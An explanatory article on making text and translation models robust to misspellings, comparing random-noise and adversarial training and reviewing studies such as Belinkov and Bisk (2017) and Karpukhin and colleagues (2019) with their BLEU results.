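# Training text models on typos and adversarial character edits

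## Character edits and training on noisy text

Training on noisy text is a way to make language software tolerate misspellings. Translation systems, classifiers and chatbots can become much less accurate when a few letters of their input change, often in places where a human reader barely notices. The method adds misspelled text to the training data and pairs it with the answer for the correctly spelled version, so that the model learns to give the same answer for both.

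Researchers train models on noisy text in two ways. In noise-augmented training, a program inserts errors without using the model to choose them, either at random or by copying from a collection of real ones. In adversarial training, the program searches for the edits that most hurt the model's current performance and trains the model on those. The search takes more computation than adding random noise, but it produces errors like those in an attack, while random noise somewhat resembles careless typing. Much of the research tests how well each method prepares a model for errors it wasn't trained on, since no training set can include every misspelling.

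### Four edits and how to count them

A character perturbation is a change to single letters or symbols that a human reader can usually see past. Most experiments build theirs from four edit types, which look like this on the word "whale":

| Edit type | Example | Possible edits of "whale" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | whle | 5 |
| Swap of two adjacent characters | whael | 4 |
| Substitution (also called a flip) | whake | 125 |
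| Insertion | whalke | 156 |

That makes 290 possible edits with a 26-letter alphabet. In *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, Norvig (2007) gives the count for a word of n letters as 54n + 25, which is 295 here, but five of those edits replace a letter with itself. A few of the remaining edits produce the same string. For example, adding an h either before or after the existing one gives "whhale". This leaves 285 distinct one-edit misspellings of "whale". Two edits can produce far more strings, and Norvig's program found 90,902 different ones for "something".

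Nearly all of these strings are junk that nobody would type, but a few are real words ("while", "whole", "shale"). In those cases the reader may not be able to recover the original word, so a program that edits at random and keeps the original answer will sometimes train the model on a wrong answer. Real writers often make such errors. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), cites estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors are valid English words.

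Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo" and at distance 2 from "Haloo". Swapping two adjacent characters takes two substitutions, or a deletion and an insertion, so "whael" is at distance 2 from "whale". Work on spelling correction usually counts a swap as a single edit, which gives the Damerau-Levenshtein distance. A paper's promise of robustness to "one edit" covers swaps only if it uses this second definition.

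### How a model reads a typo

The effect of a typo depends on the units in which a model reads text. A word-level model has a fixed list of words. The typo "whael" is not on it, so the model receives the same "unknown word" placeholder as it would for "whlae" or a rare surname. It loses the spelling and can only guess the word from context. A longer list only partly helps, because the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text, as *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains.

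When "whale" is misspelled as "whael", a character-level model receives five familiar characters, the first three in their usual places. But clean training text seldom contains that sequence.

Most current language models sit between the two and use a subword tokenizer, the component that cuts text into frequent word pieces before the model reads it. One common recipe, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs together most often in a large body of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common English words end up as single units. A misspelled word usually does not match any of them, and the tokenizer falls back on smaller pieces. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, list what the tokenizers of several well-known models do when "doctor" becomes "doctro":

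| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | doctor | doc / tro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct / ro |
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct / ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do / ct / ro |
| ByT5 (reads bytes, here single letters) | d / o / c / t / o / r | d / o / c / t / r / o |

The two spellings have no units in common in the first four models. The pieces can also mislead, since many of them have meanings of their own. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "youneg", a misspelling of "young", is split into "you" and "neg".

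Large models repair some of this damage internally. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that Meta's Llama 2 7B normally reads as one unit. When they kept the letters unchanged, the model's internal state at the last piece matched the original word more than 80% of the time at the best layer. When they introduced a typo instead, the figure was about 40%. At least for this model, splitting alone seems to cause the smaller part of the damage.

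The evidence that models should read characters directly is weaker than it appears from the table. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizer and measured what share of its clean accuracy each one lost on perturbed questions. Across all kinds of noise in five languages, the byte-reading model lost 18%, compared with an average of 22%. On English typos alone it lost 17%, slightly worse than the average of 15%, while the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer lost 8% and the one with GPT-4o's lost 24%. These figures rest on variants of only 40 questions per language, so the ranking is probably unreliable. Still, access to individual characters does not by itself make a model robust to typos, and training on noisy text tries to add that robustness.

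### Three training objectives

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make some quantity small. The methods differ in the quantity:

| Training | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | `min_θ E_(x,y) [ L(f_θ(x), y) ]` |
| Noise-augmented | `min_θ E_(x,y) [ E_(x′~Q(x)) L(f_θ(x′), y) ]` |
| Adversarial | `min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(x′ in S_k(x)) L(f_θ(x′), y) ]` |

x is a text and y is the right answer, such as a label or a translation. θ is the model's parameters and f_θ(x) is its output on x. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. E is an average, first over all training pairs (x, y). Q(x) is a random rule for misspelling x, such as "swap two neighbouring letters in one word out of ten", and x′ is a misspelled copy. S_k(x) is the set of all texts within k edits of x.

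The second objective averages the loss over the texts that Q produces. The third uses only the text in S_k(x) with the highest loss. It is usually called "min-max" because an inner search maximizes the loss and the outer training minimizes that maximum.

Suppose a film review has 1,000 possible single typos. The model labels 990 of the misspelled versions correctly, each with a loss of 0.1, and gets ten wrong, each with a loss of 4. Those ten typos might all be in the one word that states the reviewer's verdict. The review's loss is 0.1 in ordinary training, which uses the clean text, about 0.14 on average in noise-augmented training with uniformly random typos, and 4 in adversarial training, which uses the worst typo. Because the ten failures barely raise the average, training on random typos puts little weight on fixing them.

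The third objective requires a search for the worst edit, which changes as the model's parameters change. A program can prepare randomly misspelled text before training begins, because Q does not depend on the model. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound on the number of texts a complete search would cover. For a sentence of 100 characters, written with 26 letters and the space, the bound is 5,628 texts within one edit and about 32 million within two. Nobody runs the model on all of those at every training step, so in practice the search is approximate. A white-box search uses the model's parameters and gradients to guess which edit will raise the loss, while a black-box search only submits texts and examines the outputs. With either method, what is called adversarial training usually minimises the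 loss on a bad edit that is not guaranteed to be the worst one.

### Average case, worst case and the scores

The same distinction applies to testing. Average-case accuracy is the share of correct answers under randomly drawn errors. Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts for which the model is right on every allowed misspelling. This requirement is close to what Abad Rocamora and colleagues call k-robustness, which means that the model's answer stays the same for every text within k edits. In the film review above, the model is right on 99% of the single-typo versions, but the review still counts as a failure in worst-case accuracy. If every review in the test set were like that one, the model would have an average-case accuracy of 99% and a worst-case accuracy of 0%. Even an adversary who simply tries 100 random typos has about a 63% chance of hitting a harmful one.

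*Adv-BERT* (2020) measured how much the effect of a typo depends on which word it is in, using sentiment classification with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Accuracy was 92.9% on clean text and 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word. It was 91.7% when the typo was in the word that mattered least to the model's loss, and 69.0% when it was in the word that mattered most.

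The same experiment shows that the worst case is hard to find. With ten typos per text, accuracy was 53.0% under targeted typos and 39.3% under random ones. Worst-case accuracy can't be higher than the average over the same set of edits, so the targeting method had missed more damaging combinations. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

Papers on attacks often report the attack success rate instead, the share of correctly handled inputs that an attack turns into errors. If a model gets 90 of 100 clean texts right and an attack flips 45 of those, the success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 45%. The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits the attacker could make and of what kind. Papers should also report clean accuracy, the accuracy on text without inserted errors, because a defence can trade accuracy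 on ordinary text for robustness.

Translation needs a different measure because a sentence has many acceptable translations. Papers in this area usually use BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine translation and a human one from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the machine translation's words, and its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the human version, and it penalises output that is too short. A BLEU score is not a percentage of correct sentences, and scores from different languages or test sets do not compare well. BLEU is most useful for measuring how much a system's score drops when the same sentences are misspelled.

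### Who makes the errors

Error rates vary with the writer and the occasion. Jurafsky and Martin put them at 1% to 2% for people carefully retyping printed text and at 10% to 15% for web queries. The kind of error varies too. A hasty typist who knows the word tends to swap letters, drop one or hit a neighbouring key. Someone who does not know the spelling, as many language learners do not, writes something that sounds right. Most misspellings are one letter off, but in one of Norvig's two test lists, 23 of 400 were more than two edits from the intended word, including "thorts" for "thoughts" and "nite" for "night".

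The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes writers who deliberately misspell words to get spam or hate speech past automatic filters, for example by replacing a letter with a lookalike, as in "cl0sed". These writers change the word that would otherwise trigger the filter, and they can try again if it catches the first attempt.

A defence that works for one of these groups can easily fail for another. Training on random neighbouring-key slips prepares a model for the typist, but "nite" is three edits from "night", and none of them need involve a neighbouring key. Such training also puts little weight on the rare edits that a spammer will look for. Adversarial training targets those edits, within whatever set its designers allowed, but it may devote training to strings that no honest writer would produce.

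Researchers distinguish synthetic noise, which a rule generates, from natural misspellings, which people made. They may use natural misspellings in their original text or copy them from a list into clean text (Sperduti and Moreo call the copied ones "hybrid"). The two kinds of noise overlap, since a random swap can reproduce a real slip. They differ mostly in how often each error occurs, and Sperduti and Moreo warn that augmented training sets over-represent some misspellings compared with the text a model will later process. They also doubt that any training set could cover all combinations of characters. If none can, the method depends on transfer, meaning robustness to a kind of error that was absent from training.

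## Translation models trained on one kind of noise at a time

Two papers from 2017 tested transfer between kinds of noise. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) used three synthetic noises: swaps, flips, and scrambles, which shuffle all the letters of a word except the first and last. Their main task was morphological tagging, which means labeling each word with its part of speech and grammatical features such as number and tense. A character-level tagger trained on clean English got about 95% of the tags right on clean text and about 80% on text with any of the three noises. Training on the same noise used in the test brought accuracy back above 90%.

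Training on one kind of noise sometimes helped with another. A tagger trained on swaps gained about ten points on scrambled words but got slightly worse on flips. One trained on flips improved on both swaps and scrambles. The amount of noise mattered less than the kind. German taggers trained with 10%, 20% or 30% of characters flipped performed similarly.

For translation from German to English, Heigold and colleagues trained only on a mixture of the three noises, with half of the sentences left clean. On scrambled text, this raised the BLEU score of a character-based model from 5.4 to 20.0, but that of a subword-based model only from 3.6 to 9.4. The researchers advised treating the results with caution because all the errors in these tests came from simple rules.

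*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, added misspellings made by real people and covered many more combinations of training and test noise.

### Three systems and five noises

The data were transcripts of TED talks, translated into English from French (235,000 training sentences), German (210,000) and Czech (122,000). The test sets had between 800 and 1,400 sentences. Belinkov and Bisk added errors only to the French, German and Czech text, so a perfect system would produce the same English as it would without the errors.

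They compared three systems. The first, char2char, reads and writes single characters, and the second, Nematus, reads subwords made by byte-pair encoding. Both were ready-made models, available for German and Czech. They trained the third, charCNN, on the TED talks in all three languages. All their experiments with noisy training used charCNN or a simplified version of it, so they did not test how a subword model would respond to the same training.

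The charCNN model builds a representation of each word from its letters. It turns every letter into a list of 25 numbers. Each of 1,000 filters then slides along the word, covering six letters at a time, and computes a weighted sum of the numbers in its window. The model keeps each filter's largest response, and these responses together represent the word. A filter can learn to respond to a common sequence such as the German ending "-ung", which helps with rare words, but a typo inside the sequence weakens the response.

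| Noise | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two neighbouring letters, never the first or last | noise → nosie |
| Middle scramble | The order of all letters except the first and last | noise → nisoe |
| Full scramble | The order of all letters | noise → iones |
| Keyboard | One letter, replaced by a neighbouring key | noise → noide |
| Natural | The whole word, replaced by a recorded misspelling | nichts → nichst |

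The natural errors came from lists that Belinkov and Bisk compiled from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' writing. The German list covers only 1,344 words, with 2.5 misspellings each on average, but many of those words are common.

The five kinds of noise also differ in how many words they change. Keyboard noise and full scrambling apply to every word, and swaps and middle scrambles apply to every word of at least four letters. Natural noise changed only about 40% of the words in the French and German tests and 51% in the Czech one, because the lists had no misspellings for the rest. A model may therefore score higher under natural noise than under keyboard noise because fewer words were changed, even if natural errors are no easier to translate.

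### Models trained on clean text

All three systems did very badly on noisy text. These are the BLEU scores for German:

| Test text | charCNN | char2char | Nematus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 29.97 | 34.22 |
| Swap | 9.25 | 5.68 | 3.39 |
| Middle scramble | 8.37 | 5.46 | 5.16 |
| Full scramble | 1.02 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Keyboard | 6.40 | 2.96 | 0.61 |
| Natural | 14.02 | 12.68 | 10.68 |

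French and Czech followed the same pattern. Access to single characters helped a little under synthetic noise, but a translation that scores 9 is still useless. Nematus did better on middle scrambles than on swaps, even though a swap is the milder change, possibly because randomly shuffling the two middle letters of a four-letter word leaves it unchanged half the time.

Belinkov and Bisk also tried a German version of a well-known internet text that claims, in scrambled words, that scrambled words are easy to read. A native speaker had no trouble translating it, despite never having seen it before. Nematus copied most of the scrambled words into its English output, and charCNN produced phrases such as "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

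The comparison with human readers is less fair for full scrambling. Belinkov and Bisk knew of no evidence that the first and last letters have to stay in place for a reader to understand a word. However, *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* cites an experiment in which transpositions at the end of a word disrupted readers more than those inside it, and transpositions at the beginning disrupted them most. Fully scrambled text is probably hard for people too, so swaps and keyboard slips are better evidence of a gap between models and readers.

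A spell checker recovered some of the translation quality lost to natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk ran texts with these errors through Google Translate, with and without Google's spell checker, and always accepted the checker's first suggestion.

| Language | Clean | Natural errors | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

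The checker recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French. In Czech it made the loss slightly larger. It often offered a long list of possible Czech word forms, and the first was frequently wrong. A checker that used the rest of the sentence to choose among them might have done better.

*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) found that small models built for a single language pair still degrade severely under character swaps and keyboard typos, while GPT-3.5 and some large multilingual models degrade far less. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos lowered the scores of every model family in its tests.

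### A model that ignores letter order

Three of the five noises only rearrange letters, so one remedy is a model that ignores letter order. Belinkov and Bisk built one, meanChar, which represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors. "Noise", "nosie" and "iones" all have the same average, so scrambling has no effect. But different words with the same letters also become identical, such as the German "Reise" (journey) and "Riese" (giant), and only context can distinguish them.

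After training on clean German, meanChar scored 27.53 on both clean and scrambled text, about seven points below charCNN on clean text and far above it on scrambled text. Keyboard slips and missing letters do change the character average, and meanChar scored lower than charCNN on such errors, with 3.34 under keyboard noise and 9.41 under natural errors. In Czech, it scored only 3.73 even on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that the language's complex word forms may be the cause.

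Training meanChar on noisy text gave erratic results. Training on keyboard noise raised its score on keyboard-noised French from 4.27 to 29.75, but its score on keyboard-noised German rose only from 3.34 to 8.84. Some of these training runs probably failed. Because meanChar ignores letter order, a fully scrambled sentence is the same input as a clean one, so training on a mixture of full scrambling and keyboard noise amounts to training on clean and keyboard-noised sentences. In French, the model scored 34.26 on scrambled text after clean training, 31.88 after keyboard training and 13.60 after training on the mixture. The noise itself seems unlikely to have caused the drop to 13.60. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well a model that ignores letter order could learn to handle typos.

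### Training on each noise in turn

For the main experiment, Belinkov and Bisk replaced charCNN's training text with a noisy copy of the same size and trained a separate model for each noise. They call this black-box adversarial training, but the errors do not depend on the model, so it is noise-augmented training. They also trained models on mixtures, choosing one of two or three noises at random for each sentence. The German results were as follows, with the training text in the rows and the test noise in the columns:

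| Trained on | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 34.76 | 29.03 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Middle scramble | 34.26 | 34.27 | 3.50 | 5.08 | 14.43 |
| Full scramble | 33.44 | 33.75 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard | 10.13 | 8.39 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural | 8.20 | 5.73 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
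| Full scramble + keyboard | 31.57 | 31.32 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Full scramble + natural | 32.40 | 31.91 | 32.11 | 4.77 | 33.00 |
| Keyboard + natural | 13.51 | 8.99 | 1.53 | 32.23 | 33.46 |
| All three | 30.93 | 30.54 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

When the training noise matched the test noise, the model translated noisy text almost as well as the clean-trained model translated clean text. All five scores were between 33 and 35, compared with 34.79 for the clean-trained model.

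Among the scrambling noises, training on a harsher noise also prepared a model for milder ones. The model trained on full scrambles handled swaps and middle scrambles about as well as the models trained on those noises. The model trained on swaps did badly on full scrambles, scoring 2.19. This makes sense because full scrambling can produce a swap, but most full scrambles look nothing like one.

Outside that family, training on the wrong noise could be worse than training on clean text. The model trained on full scrambles scored 3.00 on keyboard noise, less than half the clean-trained model's score. Scores also fell in French, from 8.26 to 3.11, and in Czech, from 7.13 to 3.70. This is likely because a model that cannot rely on letter order must rely on which letters are present, and keyboard slips change those letters.

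Training on synthetic noise did little to prepare the model for natural errors. The four models trained on a single kind of synthetic noise scored between 13.37 and 14.47 on natural errors, compared with 14.02 for the model trained without noise. Training on full scrambles and keyboard noise together added only about a point and a half. In Czech, every model trained only on synthetic noise did slightly worse on natural errors than the one trained on clean text.

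The model trained on natural errors reached 34.59 on them, but Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same list. The German list has roughly 3,400 misspellings, and they replaced about 1.5 million words of the training text, so the model saw each misspelling more than 400 times on average. They also found that the share of test words missing from the training text was about the same with natural errors as with clean text. The model could therefore learn most of the misspellings as extra vocabulary. Belinkov and Bisk did not hold out any misspellings, so it is unknown how the model would handle real ones that are not on the list.

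The mixture of all three noises had the best average in every language. That average covers clean text and the five noises, three of which are scrambles, so it favours any model trained on full scrambling. In French, the three-way mixture averaged only slightly higher than full scrambles plus keyboard noise, at 35.70 against 35.51. The gap was much larger on natural errors alone, where the three-way mixture scored 31.77 and the other model scored 18.71.

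Belinkov and Bisk describe the three-way model as robust to all kinds of noise. This is true of the five kinds they tested, but the model was trained on all of them, if swaps and middle scrambles count as mild cases of full scrambling. Mixtures of two kinds helped little with the kinds they left out. The German score on keyboard noise was 4.77 when the mixture lacked keyboard noise, and the score on full scrambles was 1.53 when it lacked full scrambling. A mixture seems to help mainly with the kinds of noise it covers, so the result gives little reason to expect robustness to a sixth kind.

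### What the filters learned

It is somewhat surprising that charCNN can learn to read scrambled words, since its filters detect letters in a particular order. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that a filter can learn to ignore order by giving all six positions in its window about the same weight, so that it adds up the letters much as meanChar does. They also speculate that different filters specialise in different kinds of noise in the model trained on a mixture.

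To test this, they measured how much the weights vary across the six positions:

`v_d = (1/1000) Σ_f Var_j( w_f[j, d] )`

Here w_f[j, d] is the weight that filter f gives, at position j, to the d-th of a letter's 25 numbers. Var_j is the variance over the six positions, and the sum runs over all 1,000 filters. A value of v_d near zero means the filters' outputs depend little on the order of the letters.

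The variances were by far the smallest in the model trained on full scrambles, large in the models trained on keyboard or natural errors, and intermediate in the model trained on all three. This supports the idea that training on scrambles makes the filters nearly insensitive to letter order, and it fits the scramble-trained model's poor score on keyboard noise.

The intermediate average variance is weaker evidence for specialised filters. It could mean that some filters ignore character order while others track it, or that every filter does a bit of both. Belinkov and Bisk averaged over the filters, so their measure cannot distinguish these cases. They also left the clean-trained model out of the comparison, so it is unclear whether training on keyboard and natural errors raised the variance or left it at the level ordinary training produces.

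### What the natural errors look like

For their second explanation, Belinkov and Bisk looked at the errors themselves, going through about 40 of the German misspellings by hand. About 34% were phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", which sound the same, and 32% were omissions, such as "sebst" for "selbst". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and insertions. With a sample this small, either share could easily be off by 15 percentage points, so it is unclear which type is more common, but together they probably make up more than half of the list.

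Scrambling reorders a word's letters, and a keyboard slip replaces one letter with another, so none of the synthetic noises changes a word's length. A model trained only on these noises therefore gets no examples of words with missing letters.

Belinkov and Bisk concluded that making good synthetic errors will probably require knowledge of how a language sounds and how its words are built. But several of the phonetic errors they cite are plain deletions, such as "gekrigt" for "gekriegt" and "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", which a program could produce by deleting letters at random, without any knowledge of German. Other errors would be harder to imitate or correct. For example, writing "zieht" for "sieht" changes "sees" to "pulls", and only the context shows that it is a mistake.

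How they applied the noise may matter as much as which kinds they chose. They altered every training word that a given noise could alter, and they did it once, before training began. The model therefore saw the same errors on every pass through the data, and it saw almost no correctly spelled long words unless it was training on natural errors. Real text is mostly correct. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) left 60% of the words alone, drew new errors on every pass and also used deletions and insertions. They came to the opposite conclusion, that training on synthetic noise helps models handle natural misspellings.

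## Random edits in training against natural misspellings in testing

Karpukhin and colleagues trained their model only on random edits and tested it on natural misspellings. They translated the same collection of TED talks as Belinkov and Bisk, from German, French and Czech into English, and took the misspellings from similar sources.

### The recipe

Each time the model reads a training sentence, a program makes a separate random choice for every word. The word stays clean with probability 60%, and it receives one deletion, insertion, substitution or swap with probability 10% each. The program picks the position at random, as well as any new letter it needs. It leaves single-letter words alone, and its swaps never involve the first or last letter. Two passes over an English sentence might look like this:

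| Pass | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Original | Three whales swam slowly past empty fishing boats |
| First | Three whles swam slowly pasqt empty fihsing boats |
| Second | Thre whales swam slobly past emptye fishing boaks |

On average, 3.2 of the eight words change, and the whole sentence is unchanged in only about one in sixty passes. The training data therefore contains many different errors, but each word is still spelled correctly in most passes.

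### How much of the loss came back

For the test, the researchers tried to replace every word, one word in four, or one in sixteen with a listed misspelling. Many words have no listed misspelling, so the share that changed was lower. Misspellings reduced the BLEU score, and the table's last column gives the share of that loss that noisy training recovered. For German at the highest noise level, this is (23.34 − 12.49) / (34.20 − 12.49), or 50%.

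| Language | Words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained on random edits | Loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | |
| | 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 15% |
| | 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 54% |
| | 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 50% |
| French | 0% | 39.61 | 39.94 | |
| | 3.3% | 37.34 | 38.49 | 51% |
| | 13.5% | 30.48 | 34.07 | 39% |
| | 53.7% | 11.48 | 19.43 | 28% |
| Czech | 0% | 27.48 | 27.09 | |
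| | 1.6% | 26.63 | 26.51 | none |
| | 6.1% | 24.31 | 24.91 | 19% |
| | 24.5% | 16.64 | 18.91 | 21% |

The gains under maximal noise are large, especially in German, where none of Belinkov and Bisk's models trained only on synthetic noise had gained more than about 1.5 points. But at least half of the loss remains in every language. Maximal noise is also unrealistic, since few people misspell 40% of their words.

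The rows with the least noise, which appear only in the preprint, are the closest to carefully typed text, where about 1% to 2% of words have errors. In those rows, the effect of training on noise ranges from a loss of 0.12 points to a gain of 1.15. Karpukhin and colleagues report a single score for each setting, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could be chance. If the effect changes steadily between the measured noise levels, the noise-trained model starts to score higher than the clean-trained one at about 2% misspelled words in both German and Czech. The method looks more useful for text such as web queries, where 10% to 15% of words may contain errors. At about that level, it gained more than three points in German and French.

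### Deletions matter most

To find out which edits helped, Karpukhin and colleagues trained German models on one edit type at a time, and then on all the types except one. All these scores are for the test with maximal natural noise:

| Edit type | Only this type | Change from clean training (12.49) | All types but this one | Change from the full mixture (23.34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | +4.90 | 14.96 | −8.38 |
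| Insertion | 15.00 | +2.51 | 18.81 | −4.53 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | −0.50 | 20.23 | −3.11 |
| Swap | 14.04 | +1.55 | 23.07 | −0.27 |

Training on deletions alone improved the model more than training on the other three types of edit together. Swaps helped a little on their own but added almost nothing to the mixture, perhaps because a swap amounts to a deletion plus an insertion. Substitutions did not help on their own, but removing them from the mixture lowered the score by three points.

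The single-type models had errors in only 10% of their training words, compared with 40% for the full mixture. The mixture's gain of 10.85 points is larger than the four separate gains combined, but the amount of noise could explain this as much as the variety. A model trained with deletions in 40% of its words would have helped to settle this, but the researchers do not report one.

They suggest that deletions and insertions help by changing the distances between letters, which forces the model's letter filters to tolerate unexpected shifts. This may not be right. The model uses each filter's largest response wherever it occurs, so it already tolerates a shift that leaves a group of letters intact. Deletions and insertions change only the groups that span the edit, and substitutions change those too.

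A simpler explanation is that random deletions often reproduce real errors. A five-letter word has five possible deletions, so a random deletion has a 1 in 5 chance of matching a given misspelling that drops one letter. The chance is 1 in 125 for a substitution and about 1 in 150 for an insertion. This would explain why deletions do best and substitutions do badly, but not why insertions also help. Both explanations may be partly right.

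The researchers also counted how many of the natural errors in each test were a single edit away from the correct word:

| Language | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution | Swap | Loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16.6% | 26.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 50% |
| French | 11.8% | 11.4% | 9.7% | 2.6% | 28% |
| Czech | 6.6% | 6.1% | 41.7% | 0.4% | 21% |

The model regained more of the loss in languages whose errors contain more deletions and insertions. Czech has by far the most substitutions and the weakest recovery. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that random substitutions imitate real ones poorly, which fits the calculation above. This pattern rests on only three languages, though, and the German counts do not fit well with Belinkov and Bisk's hand count, in which omissions were one of the two largest groups and insertions a minor one. The hand count used a small sample, whereas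 these percentages cover every misspelled word in the test, so a common misspelling counts many times.

### What else changed

The two studies differ in more than their edit types:

| | Belinkov and Bisk | Karpukhin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training words altered | Every word the noise could alter | About 40% |
| Training errors | Fixed before training | Redrawn on every pass |
| Synthetic edits | Swaps, scrambles, neighbouring keys | Deletions, insertions, random substitutions, swaps |
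| Translation model | Recurrent network, which reads word by word | Transformer, which compares all words in a sentence directly |
| Test words misspelled (German, French, Czech) | 40%, 41%, 51% | 39%, 54%, 25% |

The tests on single edit types provide some evidence about which difference mattered. Training on swaps regained only 7% of the German loss, and training on substitutions regained none of it, even with a transformer, redrawn errors and mostly clean words. Those three changes were therefore not enough without deletions or insertions, though they may still have been necessary. Testing that would require putting deletions and insertions into every word of a fixed training set, which Karpukhin and colleagues did not try.

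A later study, *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025), varied the amount of noise separately. It imitated damaged manuscripts by deleting, swapping and replacing characters, mostly with lookalikes. Models trained with no noise or 10% noise lost about 20% of their scores on average when the test text was noisy, while models trained with 50% or 100% noise lost about 6%. The study recommends 50% as a compromise because models trained on less noise did better on clean text. But the same rules produced the training and test errors, so the best amount could differ for other kinds of errors.

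Karpukhin and colleagues also divided the natural misspellings into two parts, training on one and testing on the other, which the 2017 experiments had not done. The model behaved much like one trained without noise (they give no figures), and they suggest that the list had too little variety for the model to generalise. Belinkov and Bisk's model had therefore likely memorised most of its list. Random edits seem to prepare a model for unseen misspellings better than a short list of real errors does.

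### Reddit posts

All these tests inserted listed misspellings into well-edited talks. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested on text that people had written carelessly, using professionally translated Reddit comments that *MTNT* (Michel and Neubig, 2018) had introduced as a test of translation under noise. Training on random edits made almost no difference there. The BLEU score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction.

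The way Michel and Neubig chose the comments helps to explain this. They kept English and French comments that contained a word missing from a large clean corpus and a line to which a language model trained on that corpus gave a very low probability. Typos can make a line improbable, but so can slang ("tbh"), Reddit jargon ("upvote"), a switch of language ("This is so kawaii"), an emoji or a masked swear word. A spelling checker found only 2.2 errors per 100 words in the English comments. That is ten times the rate in a standard news test, but random edits in training had gained only 0.22 points on German text with a similar error rate.

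Many of the unusual spellings are also far from the standard ones. French writers shorten "catholique" to "catho", which takes five deletions, while the training recipe makes at most one edit per word. Nor does rearranging familiar letters teach a model new characters, such as emojis and rare symbols. Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021), in *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, found that character-based translation models fail catastrophically on characters absent from training.

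Real Reddit data helps much more. When Michel and Neubig continued training their own models on translated comments, the score rose from 21.77 to 29.73 for English to French and from 23.27 to 30.29 for French to English. The extra data taught the models Reddit's spelling along with its vocabulary and style, so the gain doesn't show how much each contributed. But Peters and Martins found that running the English comments through a spelling corrector made translations worse, which also suggests that misspelling isn't the main difficulty.

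Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate this kind of text more closely. They started with a French-to-English model trained on European Parliament proceedings and trained it further on 100,000 sentences from the same source, with spelling errors, stray function words, swear words and emoticons added at rates based on the Reddit data. On its own, this lowered the score on Reddit comments from 14.42 to 13.53. But after further training on about 20,000 Reddit examples, the model scored 25.05, compared with 23.74 for a model trained on the Reddit examples without the artificial noise step. With 10,000 Reddit examples, the advantage was only 0.18 points. The experiment had no control trained on 100,000 clean parliamentary sentences, so the noise may not account for all of the gain.

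Their other method worked better. They translated clean French sentences into English and back, using models whose training data included Reddit comments and a tag for Reddit style. This changed wording as well as spelling. Training on the resulting rough French raised the score to 20.49 before any direct training on Reddit examples. The method still depends on real comments, but it uses a small number of them to produce many more training sentences.

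Researchers nonetheless often use the Reddit data to measure robustness to noise in general. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019) describes a competition that used it as test material. The entry in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) combined robustness techniques with methods for adapting a model to a new kind of text, so a good result on this test is weak evidence that a model can handle typos. Peters and Martins wrote in 2024 that whether synthetic noise prepares models for natural errors was still an open question, citing contradictory conclusions from Belinkov and Bisk and from Vaibhav and colleagues. Part of that disagreement probably comes from using "natural noise" for both listed misspellings and Reddit comments.

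### Larger translation systems

Karpukhin and colleagues had only about 200,000 sentence pairs per language. In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020) used 4.5 million English-German pairs. They first trained transformers on clean text, then continued training on text with one natural misspelling in every second sentence, or roughly 2% of the words.

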